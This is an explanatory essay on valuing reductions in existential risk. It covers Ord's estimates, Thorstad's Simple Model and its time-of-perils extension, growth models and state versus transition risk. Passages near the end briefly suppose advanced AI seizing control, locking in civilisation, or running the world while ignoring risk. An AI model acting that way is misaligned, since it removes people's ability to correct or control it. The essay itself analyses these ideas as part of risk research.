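At Ord's rate of one in a billion per year, a lineage has about a 61% chance of lasting 500 million years, the age he gives for the nautilus. At ten times that rate, the chance is about 0.7%, so around seven in a thousand such lineages would still be alive. A single old survivor is therefore compatible with either rate. The nautilus's record is some evidence that a lineage can avoid natural extinction for a very long time, but most of the risk in Ord's one in six comes from technology, which the nautilus doesn't have.

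Later generations would also have to keep the risk down once they had lowered it. Ord thinks many people neglect this, including people who promote work on existential risk, and he praised the section of Thorstad's paper that treats it as a problem of coordination between generations. In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes a constitution for humanity that would require each generation to stay within a shrinking share of a finite budget of existential risk. For q to reach 60%, the risks of all the later centuries can add up to only about one half, a budget that three more centuries at one in six would use up.

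This is a little hard to reconcile with another of Ord's remarks in the interview. He calls the present dangerous period the Precipice and says that it could last only "a handful of centuries", since humanity would either fail or bring the risk under control. If it lasted five more centuries at the present level of risk, humanity's chance of surviving them would be 40%, well below the 60% that his two estimates imply. Ord must therefore expect the risk to start falling fairly soon. The argument that the period must be short is no reason to think that it will end well, since a constant risk of one in six per century would also make it short, through human extinction.

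### Who has to argue for q?

Thorstad's demand for reasons, not just probabilities, applies to anyone who assumes a high q. On the usual account, technology makes the present dangerous, and it is advancing quickly, so anyone who forecasts falling risk has to explain why the danger won't grow instead. When Benton raised the possibility of a safe period, another reader, Gideon Futerman, referred him to an earlier paper in which Thorstad argues against expecting one.

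Benton only outlined his reasons. He mentioned space settlement and the possibility that very advanced AI would lock in the course of civilisation. He also said the future is so hard to predict that he could not justify going below 5%. People who broadly sympathise with this view have also found such reasons thin. In *agb's shortform* on the Effective Altruism Forum, agb reports receiving "very handwavy" arguments, without numbers, that a well-aligned AI could cut risk far enough. By agb's calculation, a future with an expected length of more than a billion years requires an annual risk below one in a billion. agb asked whether anyone had a better-developed argument that allowed for the risks that would remain.

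Assuming a low q also requires justification. Someone who claims that work on this century alone could not add 10⁻⁸ to S, with r₁ at one in six, must be more than 99.9999% sure that humanity will not last a billion years even if it survives this century. That confidence may be reasonable, because a billion years is ten million centuries and humanity could fail in any of them, but it depends on a forecast of later risk just as much as Ord's 60% does.

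The two sides don't really disagree about whether an action must lower later risk. Later in the same paper, Thorstad calculates the value of a project that reduces biological risk only in this century. The project still has value because some of the worlds it saves go on to have a future. The two sides differ on how long that future is. Thorstad's calculation uses a total risk of 20% or 1% in every later century, while Ord's two estimates, applied to Bostrom's billion years, imply an average of about one in 20 million per century.

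## What is a safer century worth if later risk stays constant?

If every later century carries a risk of 20%, or even 1%, humanity's expected future is short by Bostrom's standards, and a simple formula gives the value of protecting it. The formula comes from an unpublished paper by Ord. Sittler wrote a longer exposition of it as an undergraduate in 2017, and Thorstad developed it further in *High risk, low reward* (2023), the paper Futerman recommended to Benton. In the comments on an earlier forum version, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Sittler declined joint credit for the model and noted that Ord had published a short version as an appendix to *The Precipice*.

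The Simple Model, as Thorstad calls it, assumes that every century humanity completes has the same value v, that every century carries the same risk r, and that nothing has value after extinction.

Let V be the expected value of the future at the start of a century. With probability 1 − r, humanity survives the century, which adds v, and then faces exactly the same prospects again, worth another V. With probability r, it gets nothing. So:

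V = (1 − r) × (v + V)

V = v × (1 − r) / r

The future is therefore worth 4v at a risk of 20% per century, 99v at 1% and 999v at 0.1%. If v is 1, these are the expected numbers of completed centuries. At a risk of 1%, half of the 99 expected centuries fall within the next 69 centuries.

Counting in whole centuries slightly understates the expected future, because if the world ends in the 99th year of a century, the first 98 years aren't counted. Muñoz Morán counts in years instead in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a technical report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. A risk of 20% per century is about 0.223% a year, which gives an expected future of 448 years, compared with 400 when counting in centuries.

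### Why the starting risk cancels out

Suppose a project removes a tenth of this century's risk and has no effect on later centuries. If r is 20%, the risk falls to 18%, and the project saves 20 worlds out of every 1,000. Each of them completes this century and can expect four more, so the 20 worlds gain a total of 100 centuries. If r is 1%, the project saves one world in 1,000, but that world can expect 100 centuries, including this one. The total gain is again 100 centuries, or a tenth of a century per world when averaged over all 1,000.

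In general, a relative cut f raises the chance of surviving this century by f × r. A world that survives gets this century, worth v, and a future worth v(1 − r)/r, which add up to v/r. The value of the cut is:

f × r × v/r = f × v

The starting risk r cancels out, so halving this century's risk is worth half a century, whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%.

Removing all of this century's risk is worth exactly v, the value of one century. Humanity would be certain to survive the century and would then have the same prospects it has now. The gain is one century whether humanity can now expect to last four more centuries or a thousand. So even if the future is enormously valuable, protecting only this century is worth at most v.

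Sittler's text shows how easy it is to confuse relative and absolute reductions. It puts the benefit of halving a 1% risk at fifty centuries, then a few lines later at half a century. The larger figure is correct for a cut of 50 percentage points, which is impossible when the risk is only 1%.

Ord, whom Sittler quotes, explains the result as a dilemma. If risk per century is high, there is little future to protect, and if it is low, there is little risk to remove. Ord writes that there is no "sweet spot between these extremes". Ord also thinks the benefit is roughly in keeping with the difficulty. Half a century of civilisation is worth a great deal, but halving this century's risk might require people to give up new technologies or accept much stronger security and surveillance.

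### How much is one century?

In the Simple Model, with Bostrom's figure of a billion lives per century, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 100 million lives. Bostrom gets the same benefit from a cut of 10⁻⁸ in cumulative risk. If r is 20% per century, an absolute cut of 10⁻⁸ in this century's risk is worth only 50 lives in the Simple Model, one two-millionth as much.

Thorstad uses an even smaller reduction in risk to argue that work on existential risk is not necessarily better than work on other good causes. An action that removes one trillionth of this century's risk is worth one trillionth of a century. Even if the century contains ten billion lives, the action is worth only a hundredth of a life, and lifting several people out of poverty may well do more good.

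We can't judge whether an action is worth funding from this comparison without knowing its cost, since an action with so small an effect might cost almost nothing. Thorstad's *Three mistakes* cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life. With a billion lives per century, removing one thousandth of this century's risk is worth a million lives, so it would be at least as cost-effective as bed nets at any cost up to $5 billion. The value of one century is a low limit compared with Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives, but projects worth much less than that limit could still be among the best uses of money.

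Ord makes a similar point in the comments on *Three mistakes*. If risk stays high, Ord says, the value of reducing it now falls from "overwhelming" to "large", and gets closer to the value of protecting people who are already alive. At 20% risk per century, a saved world would last five centuries on average, so this century accounts for a fifth of the benefit, compared with a thousandth at 0.1%.

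### Why higher risk can weaken the case

Most people would expect a larger danger to be a stronger reason for action. With relative cuts, the Simple Model makes the size of the danger irrelevant. With absolute cuts, a larger danger makes action less valuable. Subtracting d from this century's risk is worth:

d × v/r

For example, cutting the risk from 20% to 19% is worth 0.05v, while cutting it from 2% to 1% is worth 0.5v. Both cuts save ten worlds in every 1,000, but the worlds saved in the second case last ten times as long on average.

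| Risk per century (r) | Value of the future | Removing a tenth of this century's risk | Removing 0.01 percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4v | 0.1v | 0.0005v |
| 1% | 99v | 0.1v | 0.01v |
| 0.1% | 999v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 9,999v | 0.1v | 1v |

The last figure in the table reaches the limit of one century, because 0.01 percentage points is then all the risk there is.

Thorstad presents this as a problem for people who believe both that existential risk is high and that reducing it has astronomical value. Ord, a leading advocate of reducing existential risk, agrees with the reasoning and told Thorstad that his book *The Precipice* had already made broadly the same point. The book calls this result "contrary to our intuitions", since people who think the risk is low usually take that as a reason not to work on it.

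The result depends on using the same r for this century and for all later ones. Sittler's version keeps them apart, with r₁ for this century and r for each century after it, and then a relative cut is worth:

f × r₁ × v/r

A higher risk this century (r₁) makes the cut more valuable, because there is more risk to remove. A higher risk in each later century (r) makes it less valuable, because the saved worlds don't last as long. The two effects cancel only when r₁ and r are equal. In that case the cut is worth at most one century, while in general the limit is r₁/r centuries.

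Thorstad had cited Ord's one in six and the 19% from the 2008 conference as evidence that people in the field think risk per century is very high. Michael, a commenter on the forum version, doubted that the people behind these estimates expected such a risk in every century. Thorstad accepted that the wording was misleading and said that readers had complained about the alternative too. *High risk, low reward* defines pessimism as a view about this century only, and the model adds the assumption that the risk continues. Someone who shares Ord's view of this century but expects risk to fall later therefore need not accept the model's conclusion.

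### What if later centuries are worth more?

Thorstad calls the assumption of constant value "bonkers" in the forum version. Later centuries may have more people, who may live longer and better lives. If so, the future that a project saves is worth more than the assumption implies.

A general formula, which Thorstad credits to the mathematician David Holmes, shows how much growth can help. Humanity can't complete any later century without surviving this one, so every term in the expected value of the future contains the factor 1 − r. A relative cut f in this century's risk changes that factor to 1 − r + fr, which multiplies the whole sum by 1 + fr/(1 − r). The gain is therefore:

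V × f × r/(1 − r)

Thorstad had not checked the formula when he posted it, but this short argument proves it for any pattern of growth. Growth affects the gain only by making V larger. For example, if r is 20% and a project removes a tenth of this century's risk, the gain is one fortieth of V.

*High risk, low reward* works out several patterns. With linear growth, the Nth century is worth N times as much as the present one, and a relative cut is worth f × v/r. With quadratic growth, the Nth century is worth N² times as much, and the cut is worth f × v(2 − r)/r². An appendix adds cubic growth, which would suit a civilisation that spreads through space in every direction at a steady speed. The table gives the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk:

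| Growth in the value of a century | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% | r = 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v | 500v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v | about 5 million v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | about 75 million v | about 75 billion v |

*Summary*, Harris's plain-language account of Thorstad's paper, describes a race between growing value and accumulating risk. If value grows quadratically and risk is 20% per century, the ninth century contributes more to the expected value than any other. It is worth 81 times as much as this one, and humanity has a 13% chance of completing it. The hundredth century would be worth 10,000 times as much as this one, but the chance of completing it is about one in five billion. If risk is 0.02%, the largest contribution comes from around the 10,000th century. That century is worth 100 million times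 as much as this one, and humanity again has about a 13% chance of completing it. Steady growth takes a long time to produce very large values, and humanity is likely to have that time only if risk is low.

For the same reason, a higher r reduces the value of a relative cut in risk more when growth is faster. Without growth, raising r from 0.2% to 20% doesn't change that value. With linear growth it divides the value by 100, and with quadratic growth by about 11,000.

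Exponential growth in value can offset even a high risk of extinction. Sittler shows that when growth exactly offsets the risk, every future century adds the same amount to the expected total, which has no limit. At a risk of 20% per century, this takes growth of 25% per century, or about 0.22% a year. By comparison, the world's population more than tripled over the past century. If growth is instead 20% per century, the expected total is finite, and removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth only 0.6v.

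The objection to this model is that such growth can't continue forever. Thorstad calculates that if income per person started at $12,000 and grew by 2.1% a year, it would pass $10¹⁰⁰ within 110 centuries. Greater wealth also doesn't raise wellbeing in proportion. According to Sittler, physics allows at most cubic growth in the long run, as a civilisation expands outwards in a sphere.

Logistic growth, which is very fast for a while and then stops, is harder to dismiss. One commenter on the forum version argued that a civilisation would expand rapidly until it ran out of room, and that a century could eventually be worth more than a billion times as much as the present one. Thorstad replied that he had not considered this pattern, and Muñoz Morán later added it to the model.

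The value of reducing this century's risk depends heavily on when growth comes. In a simplified version, r is 20% forever, and the value of a century jumps to a billion times v and stays there. If the jump comes right after this century, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 80 million v. The same cut is worth about 11 million v if the jump comes after ten centuries, about 1,400v if it comes after fifty, and only 0.12v if it comes after a hundred, which is barely more than with no growth at all.

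So a high constant risk cancels growth that arrives late, but it can still allow astronomical value if growth comes early. Thorstad says expansion into space "had better begin soon". Anyone who relies on an early jump must also believe that a civilisation a billion times as valuable as ours would still face a 20% chance of total extinction every century. That is odd if the growth comes from settling many star systems, since a larger and more scattered civilisation should be harder to destroy, as the same commenter and Sittler point out. Risk would then fall as value rose, contrary to the assumption of constant risk.

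### Does effort remove a fraction or a fixed amount?

Under the Simple Model, higher risk makes no difference to the case for action if a given amount of money and work removes a fixed fraction of the risk, but it weakens the case if they remove a fixed number of percentage points.

Sittler, again following Ord, prefers relative cuts because of diminishing returns. People will probably take the easiest precautions first, so each further percentage point of risk should be harder to remove. Cutting a 1% risk by one point means eliminating it, which should be harder than cutting a 20% risk to 19%. A simple way to model this is to assume that the same effort always removes the same fraction of the risk. Muñoz Morán relaxes most of the model's other assumptions but keeps this one, for the same reason.

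The argument is persuasive for a single world that works through a list of precautions, but weaker for comparing people who disagree about r. Risk might be low because earlier generations have already taken the cheap precautions, in which case further progress would be expensive. Or it might be low because the dangers were never very great, in which case some cheap precautions may still be untried. Diminishing returns also don't imply that the fraction is the same at every level of risk. Sittler calls the assumption plausible but offers no data for it.

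Some projects are probably better described as removing a fraction of the risk, and others as removing a fixed amount. An emergency food supply that halved the chance of extinction after any nuclear war or volcanic eruption would halve the extinction risk from those disasters whether they were common or rare. Ord puts the risk from asteroids at one in a million per century, so a perfect defence against them would remove roughly that much however dangerous AI or engineered pandemics were. Assuming a billion lives per century, a defence that worked only for this century would be worth about 5,000 lives if the total risk were 20% per century, and about a million if it were 0.1%.

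*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, relies on this kind of case. It argues that even a constant risk could be far below the 0.1% a year used by the economist Nicholas Stern, a rate that another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thought at least ten times too high. Stern's rate gives an expected future of about 1,000 years, and a tenth of it gives about 10,000. According to the reply, a lower rate would significantly raise the value of dealing with any particular risk. That is correct for a project that removes one hazard of fixed size, since the project becomes about ten times as valuable at a tenth of Stern's rate. But the lower rate doesn't change the value of a project that removes a tenth of all the risk there is, unless later centuries are worth more than this one.

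Within the Simple Model, high risk strengthens the case for an intervention only if the same effort removes a larger fraction of the risk when the risk is higher. If a budget could remove a tenth of a 20% risk but only a twentieth of a 2% risk, it would be worth 0.1v in the more dangerous world and 0.05v in the safer one. This could happen if the risk is high because people have neglected it and not taken cheap precautions. Thorstad notes that those who think the risk is high also tend to think that efforts to reduce it are badly underfunded, and grants that more of this work could be "quite valuable" at current levels of spending.

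## What changes if risk falls after a dangerous period?

In the Simple Model, a safer century has limited value because the worlds that a project saves still face the same danger afterwards. Many people who think risk is high today expect it to fall. Ord told Andy Fitch in an interview for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* blog that humanity has never faced a more dangerous period and that he believes it never will. The astronomer Carl Sagan called this stage the "time of perils". He imagined that many civilisations invent technology that could destroy them, and some learn to limit its use in time while others perish.

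*High risk, low reward* models this idea by assuming that humanity faces a risk r in each of m dangerous centuries. If humanity survives them all, the risk falls permanently to a lower level, rₛ. Each completed century is still worth v.

Suppose that r is 20%, m is 2 and rₛ is 0.1%. Out of 1,000 worlds, 200 end in the first century and 160 in the second. The other 640 reach safety, where each can expect another 999 centuries. If a project cuts the first century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, 20 more worlds survive that century. Four of them end in the second century and 16 reach safety, which raises the chance of reaching safety from 64% to 65.6%. The project adds 16 × 999 safe centuries, plus the 36 dangerous centuries that the saved worlds complete. Averaged over all 1,000 worlds, the gain is about 16 centuries per world. In the Simple Model, the same cut adds a tenth of a century.

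For a relative cut f in this century's risk, the general formula is:

gain = f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^m] + f × r × (1 − r)^(m−1) × v × (1 − rₛ)/rₛ

The first term is the value gained during the dangerous period, which can never exceed v. Nearly all the value in the example comes from the second term, which multiplies the extra chance of reaching safety by the value of a safe future. Thorstad's table gives the results for a 10% relative cut when r is 20%:

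| Later risk per century (rₛ) | m = 2 | m = 5 | m = 10 | m = 20 | m = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

(A sentence in the penultimate draft of the paper gives 160 centuries for two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.1%. The formula and the table both give 16, and the figure of 160 belongs to a later risk of 0.01%.)

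A tenfold drop in the later risk makes the second term about ten times larger, but each additional dangerous century shrinks it by a fifth, so ten more dangerous centuries cancel almost all the benefit. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces the same daily chance for a year. The first has a 64% chance of surviving and should spend heavily on safety, whereas the second has almost no chance of surviving, whatever they do today, and might as well enjoy the time left.

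High risk now can also strengthen the case for action in this model. With five dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.1% per century, a 10% relative cut is worth 1.9v if the dangerous centuries carry a 2% risk each, 8.3v at 20%, and 3.2v at 50%. The second term is largest when r equals 1/m, because a lower risk leaves less to remove and a higher one makes the world less likely to reach safety. So Thorstad's finding that pessimism doesn't help the case for reducing risk holds when the danger lasts, but can fail when it is short.

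### When the two measures agree

If all the risk were in this century, cumulative risk and this century's risk would be equal. With two dangerous centuries at 20% risk each, an intervention's effect is still similar on both measures. Cutting this century's risk by two percentage points raises the chance of reaching safety by 1.6 points. With twenty dangerous centuries, the same cut raises it by only 0.03 points.

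The two measures agree only over horizons that are short compared with the expected length of the safe period. If the later risk is 0.1% per century, the project's two-point cut in risk adds about 1.5 percentage points to the chance of lasting 100 centuries and 0.6 percentage points to the chance of lasting 1,000. It adds almost nothing to the chance of lasting Bostrom's ten million centuries, which is about 10⁻⁴³⁴⁵ with or without the project. For the measures to agree over a billion years, the risk after the dangerous period must average well below one in ten million per century.

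This exposes a weakness in any model with a constant "safe" risk. Even a risk of 0.01% a year leaves only about a 10⁻⁴³ chance of surviving a million years. A civilisation that had already lasted two million years would have the same chance of surviving another million, which is hard to believe given its record. Thorstad's rates are per century, so the annual risk in the last row of the table is about a hundred times lower. That rate gives a 37% chance of surviving a million years, but only a 0.005% chance of surviving ten million.

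Anyone who expects a much longer future should therefore use a lower rate than any in the table. If risk later falls to one in a million per century, the 10% cut is worth about 16,000v after two dangerous centuries, 2,700v after ten, and less than half of v after fifty. A future this safe can make up for a moderately long dangerous period, but not for fifty centuries at 20% risk.

Risk could also keep falling instead of settling at a fixed level. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) show that humanity has a chance of avoiding a human-made catastrophe forever only if the hazard rate (the risk per unit of time at a given moment) has a finite sum over the whole future. If risk falls towards zero too slowly, catastrophe is still certain eventually.

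For example, suppose the risk is one in four this century, one in five in the next, then one in six, and so on. The chance of surviving n centuries is 3/(n + 3), which approaches zero and is about three in ten million after ten million centuries. If the risk also starts at one in four but falls faster, to one in nine, then one in 16, one in 25, and so on, the chance of survival never drops below one half.

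Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave natural risks out of this condition and cite an estimate that natural risk is below one in 870,000 a year, or about 0.01% a century. That upper bound is close to the later risk in the last row of Thorstad's table. Unless natural risk is far below it, humanity would have to remove almost all the risk it creates for itself to reach that row.

### Risks that recur and risks that people run once

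A sudden fall in risk is easier to imagine for some dangers than for others. *State vs. step risk*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines a state risk as a risk from being in a particular state, and a step or transition risk as a risk from moving to a new state. It traces the distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Asteroids are a state risk. If nobody can deflect them, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029, and the total risk grows for as long as humanity stays exposed. The size of a transition risk doesn't generally depend on how long the transition takes, because the danger comes from the change itself. The page gives AI as perhaps the clearest example of a transition risk.

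Figures for a single century can make the two kinds of risk look alike. A new technology might carry a 20% risk of extinction when people first build it and none afterwards. If they are certain to build it within five centuries, and equally likely to do so in any of them, then 40 out of every 1,000 worlds end in each of those centuries. This century's risk is therefore 4%. Only 840 worlds are left at the start of the fifth century, so the risk that century is 4.8%, and after that it is zero. A state risk of 4.4% per century also adds up to 20% over five centuries, but the total reaches 36% after ten and keeps growing.

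Postponing a transition, as the government did in the earlier example, lowers cumulative risk only if people use the extra time to make the transition safer. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) considers such a delay for AI, which it takes to be probably the largest transition risk. An extra year for safety research might lower total risk, even though humanity would face state risks for another year. A delay of hundreds or thousands of years probably wouldn't, because research would bring diminishing returns while the chance grew that someone would create another dangerous technology, such as self-replicating nanotechnology.

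According to *State vs. step risk*, most existential risk comes from transitions, because human activity causes most of it and human-made risks tend to come from transitions. This inference is loose, since people made nuclear weapons, yet the danger of nuclear war recurs for as long as the weapons exist. *Extinction risk and longtermism* treats nuclear war as a risk that builds up over time, and argues that treating superintelligent AI the same way exaggerates the chance of catastrophe. But some danger from AI could persist after the transition unless a benign system gained a permanent advantage over all its competitors.

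### Will dangerous technologies run out?

Surviving one transition helps little if another always follows. In one of two pictures of extinction risk that Sittler compares, a few causes, such as pandemics and great-power wars, produce most of the risk. If humanity survived for a thousand centuries, it would almost certainly have brought those causes under control, so risk for the survivors should fall over time.

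The other picture comes from Bostrom, who compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls are white or grey, representing beneficial or mixed technologies, but a black ball would probably end civilisation. If the urn never runs out, humanity may learn to live with every technology it has drawn and still face a new risk from the next one. Each draw is a transition risk, but endless draws at a steady pace produce a constant risk per century, as a state risk does.

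Humanity might eventually run out of dangerous technologies to invent. Ord, whom Sittler quotes, describes technological maturity as the point at which humanity has developed all the major feasible technologies and survived their creation and use. Surviving for a billion years would then require getting through a limited number of inventions, and the ten million centuries would matter much less. Nobody has a good way to count inventions that don't exist yet, and the number could still be large. With 500 dangerous technologies that each carry an independent risk of 1%, the chance of reaching maturity is about 0.7%. With 50 such technologies, or 500 at 0.1% each, it is about 60%.

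The picture of the urn fits Thorstad's main objection, that more powerful technology should make later centuries more dangerous. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) goes further and argues that general intelligence itself produces existential risk, because every major capability it provides brings a matching danger. On this view, the threats follow quickly and predictably from intelligence, and artificial general intelligence may repeat the pattern.

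The survival of one species is weak evidence for that conclusion. Intelligence also gives humanity its only chance of deflecting an asteroid or stopping a new disease with a vaccine. Still, the argument makes it harder to assume that dangers will fade just because people have survived the early ones.

### Wisdom and settlements in space

Sagan and Ord both hope that humanity will become wise enough to handle its power. Ord told Fitch that humanity's power has grown exponentially over the past few centuries but its wisdom has not kept up, and called for new institutions, such as ombudspersons who would represent future generations in a legislature. Thorstad doesn't dismiss such reforms but doubts that they could lower risk enough. A fall from 20% to 0.01% per century is a 2,000-fold reduction, whereas becoming more patient or less prejudiced is a modest and familiar kind of change.

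Thorstad tries to quantify the effect of unity, one of the virtues Ord mentions. A nation with a twentieth of the world's people already has reason to protect its own people. If the world acted as one, decision-makers would count the safety of at most twenty times as many people, so existential risk would become at most twenty times as important to them, which is far short of 2,000.

The calculation probably understates what unity could do. It measures how much decision-makers would care, and a twentyfold increase in concern would not necessarily reduce risk twentyfold. Unity would also remove some dangers directly, since rival states build weapons largely because they fear each other. But Thorstad is right that neither Sagan nor Ord explains how humanity would achieve such unity within a few centuries or maintain it.

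Settling other planets is a more concrete proposal. If three settlements each faced an independent 1% risk per century, the chance that all three would fail in the same century would be one in a million. Sittler calls such places "risk-independent islands". They help only against dangers they don't share. If a single hazard had a 0.1% chance of destroying every settlement at once, the total risk could not fall below 0.1%, however many there were.

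Thorstad accepts that settlements would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but natural risks make up very little of Ord's one-in-six estimate. The larger dangers are AI and engineered pandemics, which could reach the settlements too. Thorstad finds it hard to believe that a superintelligent machine could control all life on Earth and then be defeated by "a few stubborn Martian colonists". Distance might protect a civilisation spread over many light years, because it could have years of warning. But Thorstad expects spreading that far to take many millennia, and at 20% risk per century, humanity has only about a one in 70,000 chance of surviving fifty centuries. Settlement could keep risk low for people who had already survived the dangerous period, but it is unlikely to end that period soon.

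### Does wealth buy safety?

Economists have a more detailed argument that risk will fall. As people get richer, another dollar of consumption adds less to their wellbeing and they have more to lose if civilisation ends, so they have reason to spend a larger share of their income on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner built a model on this idea, and Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk and growth* (2019) reproduces the abstract. In the model, risk rises with economic growth and later falls, in an upside-down U known as a Kuznets curve. Humanity may now be near the peak. It has technology that could destroy it but is not yet rich enough to be willing to spend much on safety.

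Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for the time of perils, but raises several objections. In Aschenbrenner's original model, consumption drives risk, as it does with climate change, but the largest risks on Ord's list come from advances in technology rather than from consumption. Safety research can also create danger. A system that could deflect an asteroid away from Earth could also deflect one towards it, and Ord, among others, thinks developing such a system would be a bad idea. Finally, the model assumes that society divides its resources in the best way, although every country has an incentive to let others pay for global safety.

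Aschenbrenner's later version with Philip Trammell meets the first of these objections, because technology now raises risk directly. Let A be the level of technology, which sets the most that people could consume, and let x be the share of this that they do consume. They give up the rest for safety, for example by banning a risky production process or paying for pandemic detection. The hazard rate δ is:

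δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

Here δ̄ is a constant and α is positive, so better technology raises the hazard if x stays the same. Consumption C equals A × x, which means that the formula can also take this form:

δ = δ̄ × A^(α−β) × C^β

The model assumes that β is greater than α. People can then make the hazard fall by keeping their consumption fixed and putting all further growth into safety.

A planner chooses x over time to maximize expected wellbeing. At first the planner sacrifices nothing, and the hazard rises with technology. Later, extra consumption matters less and the future is worth more, so the planner starts to lower x. The long-run result depends on γ, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption declines as people get richer. If γ is above 1, the hazard eventually falls exponentially and humanity has some chance of avoiding catastrophe for good. If γ is exactly 1, catastrophe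 is eventually certain because the hazard falls too slowly, like the sequence that began with one in four and one in five. If γ is below 1, catastrophe is also eventually certain because the hazard settles at a constant level.

In a simulation with γ at 1.5, economic growth of 2% a year and a present hazard of 0.1% a year, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find a 65% chance of surviving for good. The hazard peaks at roughly 0.16% a year about 25 years from now. In the long run it declines by 0.4% a year, which means it takes about 170 years to halve. This works out to a risk of roughly 13% over the next hundred years and 9% over the hundred after that. Risk falls much more gradually here than in Thorstad's model, where it drops suddenly. The early peak isn't evidence that safety is near, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the inputs partly so that the decline would begin around then.

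They concede that writers have mostly asserted the time of perils without defending it strongly, and they think their new model withstands Thorstad's criticism of the earlier one. The new model does show that risk can fall even if every new technology is dangerous in itself. But by assuming that β is greater than α, it assumes that people can always buy enough safety to offset new dangers, which is much of what a believer in the bottomless urn would deny.

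The assumption of a single planner is also a large one. The planner may be impatient, since the result holds for a wide range of discount rates, but wealth lowers risk only if whoever controls it spends enough of it on safety. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of the original paper, a commenter objected that countries may pay for war and dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, however rich they become. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a world run by an AI that does nothing to limit existential risk. In that world, faster growth raises the hazard and shortens humanity's expected lifespan, and extinction is eventually certain.

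The growth model also shows that a policy can raise risk in the short term while lowering cumulative risk. If technology suddenly jumps ahead by ten years in the simulation, the annual hazard immediately rises from 0.10% to 0.12%, but the chance of surviving for good rises by about 0.7 percentage points because humanity skips ten risky years. Someone who looked only at the next year's risk would therefore oppose a change that makes long-term survival more likely.

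This result applies to state risks. If each new technology carries a fixed transition risk, developing them all sooner leaves cumulative risk unchanged, and developing many at once could increase it. An updated version of the paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), concludes that the growth rate with the lowest cumulative risk is typically positive and may be high. However, according to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the safest rate can be finite if transition risk rises more than in proportion to the pace of experiments, though it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

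### Could AI end the dangerous period?

Thorstad's case against a lasting fall in risk doesn't address the prominent argument that AI will end the time of perils, perhaps by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that can manage existential risks. Thorstad sets this argument aside in a footnote to *High risk, low reward*, saying it raises too many difficulties to cover in one paper. The objections to the arguments from wisdom, wealth and space settlement therefore don't answer people like Bentham's Bulldog, who expect very low risk mainly because of advanced AI.

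Others have since disagreed about this question. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which sorts speakers' arguments about AI into chains of reasoning, counts 20 optimistic chains and 16 pessimistic ones on whether advanced AI would protect humanity or replace it. In six of the optimistic chains, five speakers argue that superintelligent AI would solve threats such as nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens because it could handle problems people can't solve today. These counts measure how often speakers make each argument, not how good it is. Some of the hopes also concern something other than human survival. For example, AI-led missions could store human knowledge and DNA in space in case humanity on Earth died out, but that would still be extinction in the models here.

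Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* describes rapid AI progress as the greatest driver of existential risk today, and as something that could help humanity meet such risks if people handle it well. The time of perils hypothesis depends on both claims, since AI has to be dangerous enough to explain why risk is high now and useful enough to explain why it would be low later.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that doubts about the leading arguments for AI risk could weaken the wider case for work on existential risk, since many longtermists name AI as this century's largest danger. Without AI, Ord's estimate of the risk over the next hundred years would fall from about 17% to about 7%. The effect on later risk depends on why someone doubts the arguments. People who doubt that AI will ever be powerful enough to threaten humanity should also doubt that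 it could protect humanity from all other dangers, but those who expect powerful AI with no tendency to seize control can still expect it to end those dangers.

Protection would also have to be almost complete and permanent. *Extinction risk and longtermism* accepts Thorstad's point that removing some risks isn't enough if others remain, and suggests that a benign AI with no rivals might remove them all. It puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10%, which it describes as a subjective judgement. A system with that much control could also maintain a permanent tyranny, which would count as safe in a model that measures only extinction.

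Ord's estimates show how much the value of reducing risk this century depends on what happens to risks other than AI. Suppose the total risk this century is one in six, and a project removes a tenth of it. If the danger from AI then disappears but engineered pandemics still pose a risk of one in 30 per century, the project is worth about half a century. If AI also helps reduce the total risk to 0.01% per century, the same project is worth about 167 centuries. Nearly all of that difference comes from AI's effect on the other risks, and very little from surviving its arrival.

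## How does uncertainty about later risk affect the answer?

A project that removes a tenth of a one-in-six risk this century is worth about half a century if later risk is one in 30 per century, and about 167 centuries if later risk is 0.01% per century. Nobody knows which level of later risk is closer to the truth. Someone who thinks the two are equally likely should value the project at about 84 centuries, the average of the two values. Averaging the two risks instead gives 1.67% per century, and valuing the project at that risk gives about one century, which is too low by a factor of 84.

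Averaging the risks ignores that dangerous worlds tend to end earlier. Suppose 500 of 1,000 worlds face a 1% risk in every century, the other 500 face 39%, and we can't tell which kind of world we live in. The average risk is 20%, and 200 worlds end in the first century, just as they would if every world faced 20%. But 195 of those are dangerous worlds. That leaves 495 safer worlds and 305 dangerous ones, so the average risk in the second century is 15.5%. After ten centuries, 452 safer worlds and about four dangerous ones remain, and the average risk in the next century is 1.3%.

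In total, 456 worlds survive ten centuries, compared with 107 if every world had faced a known risk of 20% per century. The average risk among surviving worlds fell, even though no world became safer, because a world that has survived for a long time is probably one of the safer ones.

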